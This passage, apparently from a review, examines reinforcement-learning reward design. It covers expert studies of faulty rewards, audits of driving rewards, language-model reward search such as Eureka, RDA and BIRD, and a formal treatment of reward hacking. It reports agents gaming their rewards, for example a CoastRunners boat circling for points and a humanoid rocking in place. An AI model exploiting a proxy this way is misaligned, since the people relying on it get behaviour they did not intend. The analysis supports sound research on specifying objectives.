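Each reward function in the study consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One participant assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, and −1 to being both, which they considered worst. They thought thirst was worse than hunger, so they chose 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty.

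Under this reward, the optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. Suppose the food is nine steps away, which is the greatest distance on the smaller of the two grids in the study. A successful trip goes roughly as follows:

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eat until thirst returns | about 10 | 1 | 10 |
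| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1 | −9 |
| Whole trip | 28 | 0.13 | 3.7 |

If drinking keeps thirst away, an agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 per step, or 8.4 in the same time. The trip is also worth less than the table shows, because the agent has only a 39% chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty.

The participant had ranked the states by how good they were to be in. But a learner adds up rewards over time, so it may earn more by staying in a mildly good state forever than by taking a long path to an excellent one.

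### What thirty experts wrote

Booth and colleagues gave the problem to 30 people at four American research universities who had experience with reinforcement learning. Seventeen were PhD students. Participants had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and talked through their decisions as they worked. Each received $40, and the ten whose agents performed best were to get another $10.

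The researchers then calculated the optimal policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed for as long as the policy for the simple 0-or-1 reward did. In the easiest layouts, where the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. When the food and water were as far apart as possible, only 14 passed. The other 16 experts (53%) had written a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour in at least one layout.

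One reward that passed only the easier test gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. When the food is three steps from the water, a successful trip earns about 0.7 per step, compared with 0.5 for standing at the water. At nine steps, a successful trip earns only about 0.5 per step and most trips fail, so the optimal policy is to stay and drink. The participant who wrote this reward had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water.

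Most participants (83%) at some point chose numbers by ranking how good each state was. Only 30% talked about how rewards would accumulate. Booth and colleagues consider neglect of accumulation the main cause of the invalid rewards.

The experts presumably all knew what the agent should do, so their mistakes are evidence against the idea that knowing the solution is what makes a reward correct. A designer who knew only that hunger was bad, and rewarded the agent for not being hungry, would have written a reward that worked in every layout.

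All the available algorithms could learn from that simple reward, yet 97% of participants added something to guide the agent. The bonus may have encouraged this, since it depended on accumulated performance and a shaped reward can speed up learning. Participants tried about four different rewards on average.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A reward can also work well with one learning algorithm and badly with another. To measure this, Booth and colleagues generated 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty and trained ten Q-learning agents on each. They judged every agent by the number of steps it spent without hunger, whatever reward it was trained on. They repeated the training with other discount factors and another learning rate, which sets how far the agent moves its estimates after each step.

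One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other state. Averaged over 1,000 runs for each discount factor, agents spent about 24% of their training without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 3% at 0.99.

To see how common such reversals were, Booth and colleagues ranked the rewards by performance under each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on the order of about 54% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

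We should expect some disagreement here, because the discount factor helps determine which policy is optimal, as it did in Murphy's corridor. Averages of ten runs are also noisy, which lowers the correlation. But the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is optimal, and changing it gave a tau of only 0.11.

The rankings of rewards also depended on the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues took 107 rewards that participants had tried, all valid in the easier layouts, and trained agents on them with four algorithms. In four of the six pairs of algorithms, the rankings were essentially unrelated, and the highest tau was 0.25. One reward kept agents fed for about 232,000 of a million steps with one algorithm and for 107 steps with another. The researchers had chosen this reward for its large gap, and in 30 further runs the gap shrank to about 139,000 steps against 15,000.

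They also looked for this kind of overfitting in the participants' own choices. They counted a final reward as overfitted if the participant had earlier tried one that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted by this measure. One of them had tried a reward that kept agents fed for about 138,000 steps with a standard algorithm, but submitted one that kept them fed for about 1,000.

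The 68% is harder to interpret than the 53%. With three earlier rewards and three algorithms, a participant had nine chances to qualify, and a difference of 2% of the training steps was enough, so some would have qualified by luck. The measure also does not account for the algorithm and settings the participant chose to go with the reward.

Overfitting is another reason not to trust good behaviour after training, because that behaviour may show only that the reward suits the algorithm. Booth and colleagues recommend that designers write two rewards, one that defines the task and one that they tune to help the learner.

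### An audit of rewards for driving

Driving, unlike Hungry Thirsty, has no exact measure of success. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every such paper they found at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and some from respected specialist driving venues. They arbitrarily chose ten for closer study and asked those papers' authors for missing details.

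They applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four indicates a fault in the reward, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and arguably 2 more |
| Order of preference | A worse drive that scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
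| Risk tolerance | Dangerous driving that scores higher than staying parked | All 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | Bad habits in the trained agent that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that the reward leaves out | No count |
| Double counting | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Changes to the reward made to improve the agent's performance | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
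| Incomplete description | Details of the problem missing from the paper | 9 of 10 papers |

The shaping terms rewarded behaviors such as steering straight, overtaking and staying in the middle of the lane. Knox and colleagues point out that these are ideas about how to drive well, and that each is wrong in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten papers chosen for closer study used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the reward for the task itself or discussed whether it might change the optimal policy.

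In one of them, a car in a racing game never learned the best line around the track, partly because the reward encouraged it to stay in the centre. This is the mild loophole in the table. It is also a good example for the sceptic, since the designers had put a partial solution into the reward and the agent could not get more reward by improving on it.

### A crash compared with staying parked

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with one that stays parked. They assumed everyone would prefer the second. One of the rewards came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. It added 1 for each metre of progress along the route and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracted 2 each for moving fully onto the pavement and moving fully into the opposite lane. For collision damage, it subtracted at most 0.00002, when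 the car was completely wrecked.

On a route of 1 kilometre, a car that reaches 60 km/h and is wrecked halfway, entirely in the wrong lane, earns

$$500 + 3 - 0.00002 - 2 \approx 501$$

A parked car earns a reward of 0, and a car that completes the route earns 1,003. Knox and colleagues interpret these weights to mean that wrecking the car lowers the reward as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress.

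Two of the nine rewards passed this check, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk each would tolerate. One was for crossing a junction. It gave −0.01 for each step of a fifth of a second, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. A car that crashes halfway earns −10.1, one that waits until time runs out earns −1, and one that gets across in four seconds earns 0.8. If the car gets across with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes, driving and waiting are worth the same when

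$$0.8p - 10.1(1-p) = -1$$

This gives $p \approx 0.835$, or about five successes for every crash. Any policy that crashes less often than that scores higher than waiting. On such short trips, this crash rate amounts to one collision every 110 metres.

Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving scored higher than staying parked as long as the car crashed less than once per kilometre. That threshold is about 2,000 times the crash rate Knox and colleagues estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

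These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine rewards was for the racing game, where crashes hurt nobody. Low penalties also have a practical purpose, because an untrained agent crashes often and a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the final reward can still describe acceptable driving if the designer starts with a small penalty and raises it to its proper value as the agent improves, or begins training from a policy that already drives reasonably well.

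### How revision brings in the designer's idea of the solution

Researchers used much the same method for all eight papers whose authors described their process. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, and changed the weights or terms until the agent drove satisfactorily. They didn't have to write down a target policy, but they rejected rewards that produced driving they disliked, so the final weights depended on their idea of good driving as well as on the algorithm.

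The sceptic describes common practice fairly well in this respect. Designers apply their knowledge after writing the reward, each time they watch an agent and decide that something looks wrong. Still, this requires only the ability to judge behaviour, which is much less than the ability to produce it, just as a passenger who can't drive can still object to a swerve.

When nobody has solved a task, a designer can keep revising the reward by checking the outcome, without knowing how to achieve it. If they check whether the behaviour looks familiar instead, they may reject a solution better than any they had imagined. For example, if the designers of AlphaGo Zero had adjusted its reward until it opened like a professional, they might have trained away the corner sequences it came to prefer.

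Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of trial and error. Designers may tune a separate shaping reward, and they may correct the main reward when watching an agent changes their understanding of what the task requires. The bonus for overtaking in Gran Turismo is hard to classify because its designers had discovered something about the task, that progress around the track was not the same as winning, but responded by rewarding a way of driving.

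Revision can correct only the faults that someone notices. Knox and colleagues suspect that revision explains why they found no catastrophic loopholes, since a designer would see a car driving in circles and change the reward. The preference for crashing over staying parked is easier to miss, because watching a moving car does not show what it would have scored by staying still.

The layouts in Hungry Thirsty had a similar effect. The food and water had 12 possible placements, chosen at random for each new agent, and four of these put them at opposite corners. A participant who trained four agents had about a one in five chance of never seeing such a layout.

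Testing a reward only on the hardest cases may miss some of its faults. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, built a program that suggests environments likely to expose a fault in the current reward. In tests with simulated designers, its suggestions led to better rewards than environments chosen at random or by difficulty. One useful environment was a road with only two other cars, where the reward made the agent crash.

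In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan had designers write a separate reward for each environment and used an algorithm to infer a common objective from those rewards. Their method builds on inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted.

### Advice for designers

The main advice in the driving audit is to reward outcomes and let the learner find out how to achieve them. This can be difficult even for an outcome as simple as progress. Suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers halfway, while another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both cover half of the distance on average, so they earn the same average reward if reward is proportional to progress, but most passengers would much rather have a trip cancelled than be dropped halfway.

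Outcomes also come in different units. Knox and colleagues suggest converting them all to money, as governments already do for some. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

Knox returned to the subject with MacGlashan in a 2024 workshop paper, *How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives*. Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* lists discounting, along with shaping and trial and error, as a source of misaligned rewards. For example, one of the driving papers used a discount factor of 0.9 with steps of a tenth of a second, so a collision five seconds away counted for only about 0.5% of its penalty. The agent would have had little reason to avoid a crash until just before it happened.

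*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward's ranking of behaviour matches a person's, intended to make such faults easier to find. The measure extends the comparison between crashing and staying parked to many kinds of behaviour, but it can mislead if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts from a plain-language description of the task. The designer identifies the basic objectives, finds measurable outcomes that represent them, keeps a few of those outcomes, and sets the weights by asking people which results they prefer. None of these steps requires a target policy, although someone still has to think of everything that matters. The paper notes that even experts commonly design rewards by trial and error.

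In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) treat writing an objective and predicting its effects as separate skills. They study both in people without AI expertise, and compare writing rewards with naming a goal. The experts in Hungry Thirsty knew what they wanted the agent to do, and their main difficulty was predicting what their reward functions would make it do.

### What is known about industry

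None of these studies measures how often companies train agents on faulty rewards. The 53% rate of invalid rewards comes from 30 participants, so its margin of error is about 17 percentage points, even if we treat them as a random sample of experts. The participants were university students and researchers who had an hour to spend and little at stake. A company can assign a team to the problem for months, but its task is probably much harder than a grid with 16 or 36 cells.

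The driving audit covers more realistic problems, but most of the papers in it demonstrate learning methods in simulation. A company preparing cars for public roads might choose quite different penalties and might not publish them.

Outsiders know how reward functions are written mainly from developers' own accounts of successful projects. Sony's researchers said they had spent a lot of time working out what to change to make their Gran Turismo agent superhuman. OpenAI's team for the video game Dota 2 seems to have revised its reward function less. According to Mathewson, people who knew the game well chose the rewarded signals and their weights at the start, and the team reported adjusting them only "a handful of times" afterwards. When the team tried rewarding only wins and losses, the agent still learned, but about ten times more slowly.

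## Experiments with automated search for reward functions

If someone supplies a way to score the trained agent, a computer can search for a reward function by trial and error, so the designer doesn't have to write one.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto set out the problem formally in 2009. They distinguished the reward, from which the agent learns, from a fitness function, by which the designer judges what the agent does. The reward design problem is to find

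$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate rewards, $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy the learning algorithm produces when it trains on reward $R$ in environment $M$, and $F$ is the fitness of that policy. The expectation averages over randomness in training. If a robot trained on one reward picks up an object in 60% of attempts and a robot trained on another succeeds in 85%, the second reward is better, even if its terms look odd.

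The formula uses the policy that training produces, not the optimal policy under $R$. Such a search could therefore select the bonus of 0.20 in Murphy's corridor, as long as the learning algorithm never found the loop.

### Why the best reward can differ from the designer's objective

A designer who has a fitness function can usually turn it directly into a reward. No other reward can do better for an agent that learns and plans perfectly, but another reward can do much better if the agent is limited.

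Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a bird on a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps. The bird cannot see a worm until reaching it. The bird plans with a model learned from experience, but the model does not include where the bird has recently looked, so it predicts food in places the bird has just emptied.

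The researchers searched over rewards with two terms, one for eating and one for doing something the bird had not done recently. The best reward they found was

$$R = 0.147\,e + 0.989\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where $e$ is 1 just after the bird has eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same state. An action it took two steps ago earns about 0.49, and one it last took 20 steps ago earns about 0.94. Eating adds only 0.147.

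| Reward | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| 1 for each worm | 1.09 |
| None (the bird acts at random) | 60.5 |
| The best reward found | 408.7 |

With a reward for worms alone, the bird got stuck after about one worm. The best reward kept it moving from corridor to corridor, which made up for the fault in its model. The designers had chosen the reward's two terms because they guessed that rewarding novelty might help. To make that guess, they had to understand the bird's weakness but did not have to work out a route.

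In a second experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent could open boxes to find food, but in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave the hungry agent a smaller penalty when it opened a box than at other times, so the agent practised on empty boxes and was ready when food appeared. Some reward functions made it open boxes even more often, but then it didn't take the time to eat.

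In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis showed how the benefit depends on the agent's limits. In one experiment, the bird could see the worm, which was never more than six steps away, and its only limit was how far ahead it planned. A bird that planned six steps ahead did as well with a reward of 1 per worm as with any adjusted reward. Birds that planned less far ahead did significantly better when an algorithm adjusted their rewards during their lives. If the worm is six steps away and the bird plans only three steps, every plan earns 0 under the plain reward, so the bird has no basis for choosing between them.

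A bird that doesn't plan prefers actions with a high immediate reward, so a good reward for it must contain a solution, as the shaped reward built from $V^*$ did. When Sorg and colleagues let their algorithm set a separate number for every observation and action, even this bird came close to the best possible performance. The resulting reward did encode a solution, as the sceptic would expect, but the algorithm had found that solution by counting the worms the bird ate, without a designer supplying it.

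This kind of reward design goes further than potential-based shaping, because a limited agent may need a reward that permanently changes its behaviour. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives the example of an agent that repeatedly makes bad decisions in situations it cannot model well. A designer could penalise the agent for entering those situations, even though the designer does not object to the situations themselves.

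### Eureka and the use of language models

Early searches either tried a large number of reward functions or tuned the parameters of a formula the researchers had fixed beforehand. Language models that can write code made it possible to search more freely. The best-known system of this kind is NVIDIA's Eureka (2023).

Eureka gives a language model a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment, with any existing reward function removed. The model writes a batch of reward functions, and Eureka trains a policy on each. Eureka then keeps the reward function whose policy has the highest fitness, shows the model how the value of each term in that function changed during training, and asks for an improved batch.

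*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one real iteration, for a simulated robot arm that has to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, with terms including reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred. Each reward trained a policy for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst never did. Eureka kept the reward that produced the best policy and gave the language model a record of how its terms had changed during training. If the reaching term had climbed while the pressing term stayed flat, for example, the record could have indicated to the model that the arm was hovering over the button without pushing it.

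Eureka's original configuration ran five rounds of 16 candidates each (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *MLREF*), so a full search could involve training 80 policies. Its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on most of the original test tasks, according to Cardenoso and Caarls (2025, *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*).

Part of Eureka's success comes from trying many rewards and keeping the best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gave Eureka a budget of 16 candidate rewards and varied how they were split, from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The split made little difference on seven of ten tasks. On the other three, the single round did worst, so feedback from earlier attempts probably helps most when the first attempts don't solve the task.

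The researchers also checked whether revision brought the rewards closer to the hand-written ones that came with the tasks. Their distance measure ignores potential-based shaping and is 0 when two rewards favour the same policies. Across four search methods and ten robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations and rose in ten, so the searches were not gradually recovering the hand-written rewards. Rewards closer to the hand-written ones did not produce better policies either.

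Eureka still requires someone to supply the fitness function, and newer methods often do too. For example, Liu and colleagues' method also takes the fitness function as given, though it improved results on 17 tasks by storing useful pieces of reward code and combining them in later rounds.

Cardenoso and Caarls object that writing the performance measure can be as difficult as writing the reward. Their system, LEARN-Opt, has language models write both from a plain description of the robot and its objective. They report results comparable to or better than Eureka's. However, most of the rewards the system wrote were poor, so it needed several runs to find a good one. And if a language model writes a measure that doesn't match the intended objective, the search will select rewards that fit the wrong objective.

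### A model that watches the behaviour

A success rate also may not reflect how a robot succeeds. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, asked for a reward that would make a simulated humanoid walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. Eureka's reward led the humanoid to throw the package to the target. The success test checked only the package's final position.

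Their system, RDA, replaces the success rate with a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. It works as follows:

- The model divides the instruction into smaller steps, such as placing both hands on the package.
- It writes several rewards, and RDA trains a policy on each.
- It watches recordings of each policy, scores every step between 0 and 1, and explains the scores.
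- RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score, and the model uses the explanations to revise both the steps and the reward.

In one round, the humanoid leaned its torso against the package instead of using its hands. The model gave the hand-placement step 0.5 and multiplied the reward for forward motion by the smaller of the two hands' contact values, so that motion counted only when both hands were touching the package. If the left hand has a contact value of 0.8 and the right has 0, the smaller value is 0 and the humanoid earns nothing for moving the package, whereas multiplying by the average, 0.4, would still reward it.

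Lee and colleagues compared the systems by success and by "alignment", meaning how well the behaviour followed the instruction.

| Tasks and reward | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 12 table-top tasks, hand-written guiding reward | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 12 table-top tasks, Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 12 table-top tasks, RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 4 humanoid tasks, hand-written reward | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 4 humanoid tasks, Eureka | 0.47 | slightly above RDA |
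| 4 humanoid tasks, RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On the package task, RDA reached full success early in the search, when its alignment was only 0.30, and later raised alignment to 0.68. A search that stopped at full success would have ended with a humanoid that leaned.

These alignment scores came from GPT-4.1, not from people. RDA had used GPT-5's judgements to select its rewards, so we should expect it to score well when a similar model judges the result. If both models miss the same faults, the scores are too high. But the recordings show the throwing and leaning, so the success test did not cover everything in the instruction.

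### Six search methods under the same conditions

Studies of reward search are hard to compare because they use different language models, learning algorithms and tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs search methods under matched conditions, and compares six published methods, including Eureka and RDA, on up to 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward function. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight, and the sixth, CARD, trained four.

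REvolve did best overall. It keeps several groups of reward functions and combines or alters the better ones in each group. On the humanoid tasks, it did worse than RDA. No other method consistently beat the rest. CARD did worse than the others, but by less than one might expect given that it had a tenth of the training.

The researchers then took 30 individual design choices, some from published methods and some of their own, and tested each on nine tasks by switching it on in existing methods. Four clearly helped:

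- saving the policy at several points in training and keeping the version that scored highest on its own reward;
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback;
- using task success as the fitness function;
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its earlier work.

With 30 comparisons and 95% intervals, chance would produce slightly less than one apparent benefit on average, so at least one of the four is probably real. But many choices that their inventors had thought promising, including most of the researchers' own, had small or unclear effects. Intuitions about how to improve a search seem to transfer poorly between tasks, as do intuitions about how to write rewards.

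The researchers next tried to build a better method from simple parts, starting with RDA and testing 24 versions on four robot-arm tasks. The resulting method, ERA-U, adds five features to RDA. The language model explains the purpose of a reward before writing it, and the search keeps the version of each policy that did best on its own reward. The judge gives finer scores, averaged over two judgements, and receives measurements from the simulator as well as images. Finally, the search replaces its current best reward only when a new one scores higher.

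ERA-S is the same method, except that it ranks the candidates by the benchmark's own reward (or by task success where available) instead of by the model's judgement. ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second, although one passage of the paper puts REvolve ahead of ERA-U. ERA-S and ERA-U kept their places when the researchers left out the tasks they had used during development.

ERA-U does not use the benchmark's scores while it searches for a reward. However, the researchers used success rates to choose among its 24 versions, so a human-written fitness function still influenced the method.

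### Two people watch the results

High scores are useful only if they reflect what the designer wanted. To check this, two of the researchers watched 257 short recordings of policies from the searches. They rated every recording for completion (whether the robot achieved the task) and most for naturalness (whether it did so in the way they expected). They did not know which method had produced each recording.

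The researchers compared the completion ratings with the benchmark scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, is 1 for identical rankings.

| Tasks | Recordings | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm on a table) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
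| Assistax (robot that assists a person) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

The study is very small, and both raters had helped write the paper and knew its purpose. They may not judge robots as other people would. Their ratings of completion had a correlation of 0.83, but this is based on only the 24 recordings that both watched. The interval for Assistax is so wide that the true correlation could be zero or about as high as for Meta-World. HumanoidBench contributed only two tasks, so its interval is probably too narrow.

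The averages suggest that the ratings and scores diverged for different reasons on the two benchmarks. On Assistax, people's ratings were higher than the benchmark scores. A robot could hold a tool in a plausible position near a person without touching the right spot, and the raters often couldn't tell from the recording. On HumanoidBench, people's ratings were much lower than the scores. The benchmark rewarded the robots for staying in roughly the right posture and moving forward, but the raters did not think the robots were walking or crawling. Nearly all the ratings were close to the bottom of the scale, so there was also little variation for the scores to match.

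Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some of these policies flailed their limbs. To test whether training alone caused this, the researchers programmed two humanoids by hand, one to hop while facing backwards and the other to rock in place. These earned comparable rewards, so the benchmark's reward was at fault, not only the search.

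A policy for scratching a simulated patient's itch also scored well on the reward that came with its task. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers note that this would be enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored low on a separate reward in the same benchmark that was meant to represent patients' preferences.

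### Whether judging is easier than specifying

The sceptic requires a designer to know both the policy and the reward. These searches remove both requirements, because the learning algorithm finds the policy and the search finds the reward. But the fitness function has to be right, even for behaviour that no one has thought of. Sorg sets this difficulty aside by assuming that designers understand their own preferences, although he observes that in practice they often do not. For example, a designer might ask for a car that reaches its destination without crashing, and then discover that it drives on the shoulder.

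A search also needs a more accurate fitness function than checking a single agent does. Suppose a judge wrongly gives top marks to one bad policy in 20, and its mistakes are independent. If a search trains 40 policies and all of them are bad, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets top marks, and the search selects it. A larger search finds more good policies, but it also produces more bad ones that the judge could wrongly give top marks.

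The claim that judging is easier than specifying holds up well for some of the tasks in BIRD, such as pressing a button, where anyone can see whether the button has gone down. Walking is an even better example, because the benchmark's designers tried to specify it and wrote a reward that a humanoid could earn by rocking in place. People can provide a better check than that reward even if they can't describe a good walk in numbers. The raters recognised the failure immediately. They gave the lowest possible score in 70 of 73 naturalness ratings for humanoids and were highly confident in every one.

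For the robot that scratches an itch, by contrast, writing a test is easier than watching for the fault. A recording doesn't show how hard the robot is pressing, but a simulator can measure the force exactly, and a designer who thinks of the danger can set a limit in one line of code. A judge, whether a person or a model, needs access to whatever determines success. The raters were also less sure on tasks like this, with high confidence in only 47% of their naturalness ratings for Assistax.

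When Claude Opus 5 rated policies with low benchmark scores, its ratings were about as close to the benchmark as the human raters' were. For high-scoring policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. The researchers conclude that the model is weakest at telling a good policy from a very good one. That would limit how much a search that relies on its ratings could improve. However, the comparison assumes the benchmark is correct, and on the humanoid tasks a judge who disagreed with a high score would often have been right.

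None of these experiments tests an unsolved task. People know how to press buttons and walk, even if they couldn't program every movement of a robot's joints. The benchmarks are also public, so the language models' training data may have included ideas for solving them. The experiments show that the designer doesn't have to write down a solution, but not that the searches can find one that nobody knew or had written about.

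The raters judged naturalness by whether a robot had completed its task in the way they expected. When the optimal policy is unknown, selecting for high naturalness ratings would therefore carry the same risk as revising a reward until the behaviour looks familiar. Raters could instead mark down only faults they can name, such as pressing too hard on a patient's arm, and accept movements that are merely strange.

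## Scores won by behaviour nobody intended

Raters can mark down a harmful or absurd movement only after an agent has learned it. Before training, a designer who doesn't know the optimal policy has only the reward formula to examine, and can't tell from it which behaviour will earn the most reward. In two early cases, experienced researchers failed to foresee that behaviour.

### A boat race and two bricks

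OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the video game CoastRunners. Most players think the aim is to finish a boat race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

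DeepMind (2020) classes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, much as the reward for approaching the goal did for Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle. But OpenAI's researchers took this reward from an existing game rather than designing it themselves. It had worked well enough in the game because human players usually try to finish the race.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when they rewarded only stacking, so they added smaller rewards for earlier steps. In the final version, the arm earned 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 centimetres, up to 0.5 for carrying it towards the other brick, and 1 for stacking it.

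In earlier versions, the arm sometimes gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. It also learned to flip the brick over, because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point. In another case it held the brick and never stacked it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

With the final values, this last incentive can be strong. Suppose 100 steps of an episode remain and the arm is holding the brick just above the other one. If it stays there, it earns nearly 0.5 per step, or about 50 in total. Suppose that if it lets go, it earns nothing for 5 steps, then 1 per step for the remaining 95 if the brick lands properly and nothing if it doesn't. Letting go then earns more on average only if the brick lands properly more than about 53% of the time, and an arm that has just begun to try stacking will succeed much less often.

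A perfect learner would still stack the bricks under these values, so the difficulty is in guiding a learner to that behaviour. The boat's reward had a deeper fault because, according to OpenAI, circling earned more than an agent could get by completing the course normally. A better learner would therefore have had even less reason to finish.

### When two rewards disagree

Joar Skalse, Nikolaus Howe and colleagues asked when a designer can rule out such surprises. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, they compare a proxy reward with a true reward, meaning one that captures the intended task exactly. Two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

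$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are a policy's expected returns under the two rewards. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy return can never lower the true return.

Suppose a robot can clean a room thoroughly, clean it quickly, or sweep the dirt under the rug. The proxy reward comes from a camera that measures visible dirt, so hiding the dirt scores the same as cleaning quickly.

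| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean thoroughly | 10 | 10 |
| Clean quickly | 6 | 6 |
| Hide the dirt | 2 | 6 |
| Clean thoroughly 25% of the time, hide the dirt 75% | 4 | 7 |

For the three basic policies, the proxy is unhackable because it never reverses the true reward's ranking, although it gives a quick clean and hiding the dirt the same score. If the robot can also choose at random, the policy in the last row becomes available. The two rewards are then hackable, because this policy scores higher than a quick clean on the proxy (7 to 6) but lower on the true reward (4 to 6).

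Skalse and colleagues consider environments with finitely many states and actions, where the learner can use any stochastic policy. They prove that two rewards are unhackable in such an environment only if they rank all policies in the same order or at least one of them gives every policy the same return. A reward that gives every policy the same return is useless for training.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is linear in its discounted visits to each state and action. If we treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are these visits, policies with equal return under a given reward lie on a flat surface. If the surfaces for two rewards cross at an angle, moving into the gap between them raises one return and lowers the other. The stochastic policies fill a solid region, so some of them lie in that gap. If the surfaces coincide, the two rewards rank all the policies either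 identically or in reverse, and reverse rankings are hackable.

The theorem still holds if we consider only policies whose proxy return is within a fixed margin of the best, however small. Good training is therefore not guaranteed to avoid the problem, even if it brings a capable learner near the proxy's optimum. The theorem also holds for policies that are almost deterministic.

The result for finite sets of policies is more encouraging. For any true reward, some useful proxy ranks the policies differently but is unhackable. The cleaning example shows why. If a proxy starts out identical to the true reward and its score for hiding the dirt gradually rises from 2, the ranking stays the same until that score reaches 6 and ties with a quick clean. The order reverses only above 6. At exactly 6, the tie makes the proxy's ranking differ from the true reward's, but the proxy is still unhackable.

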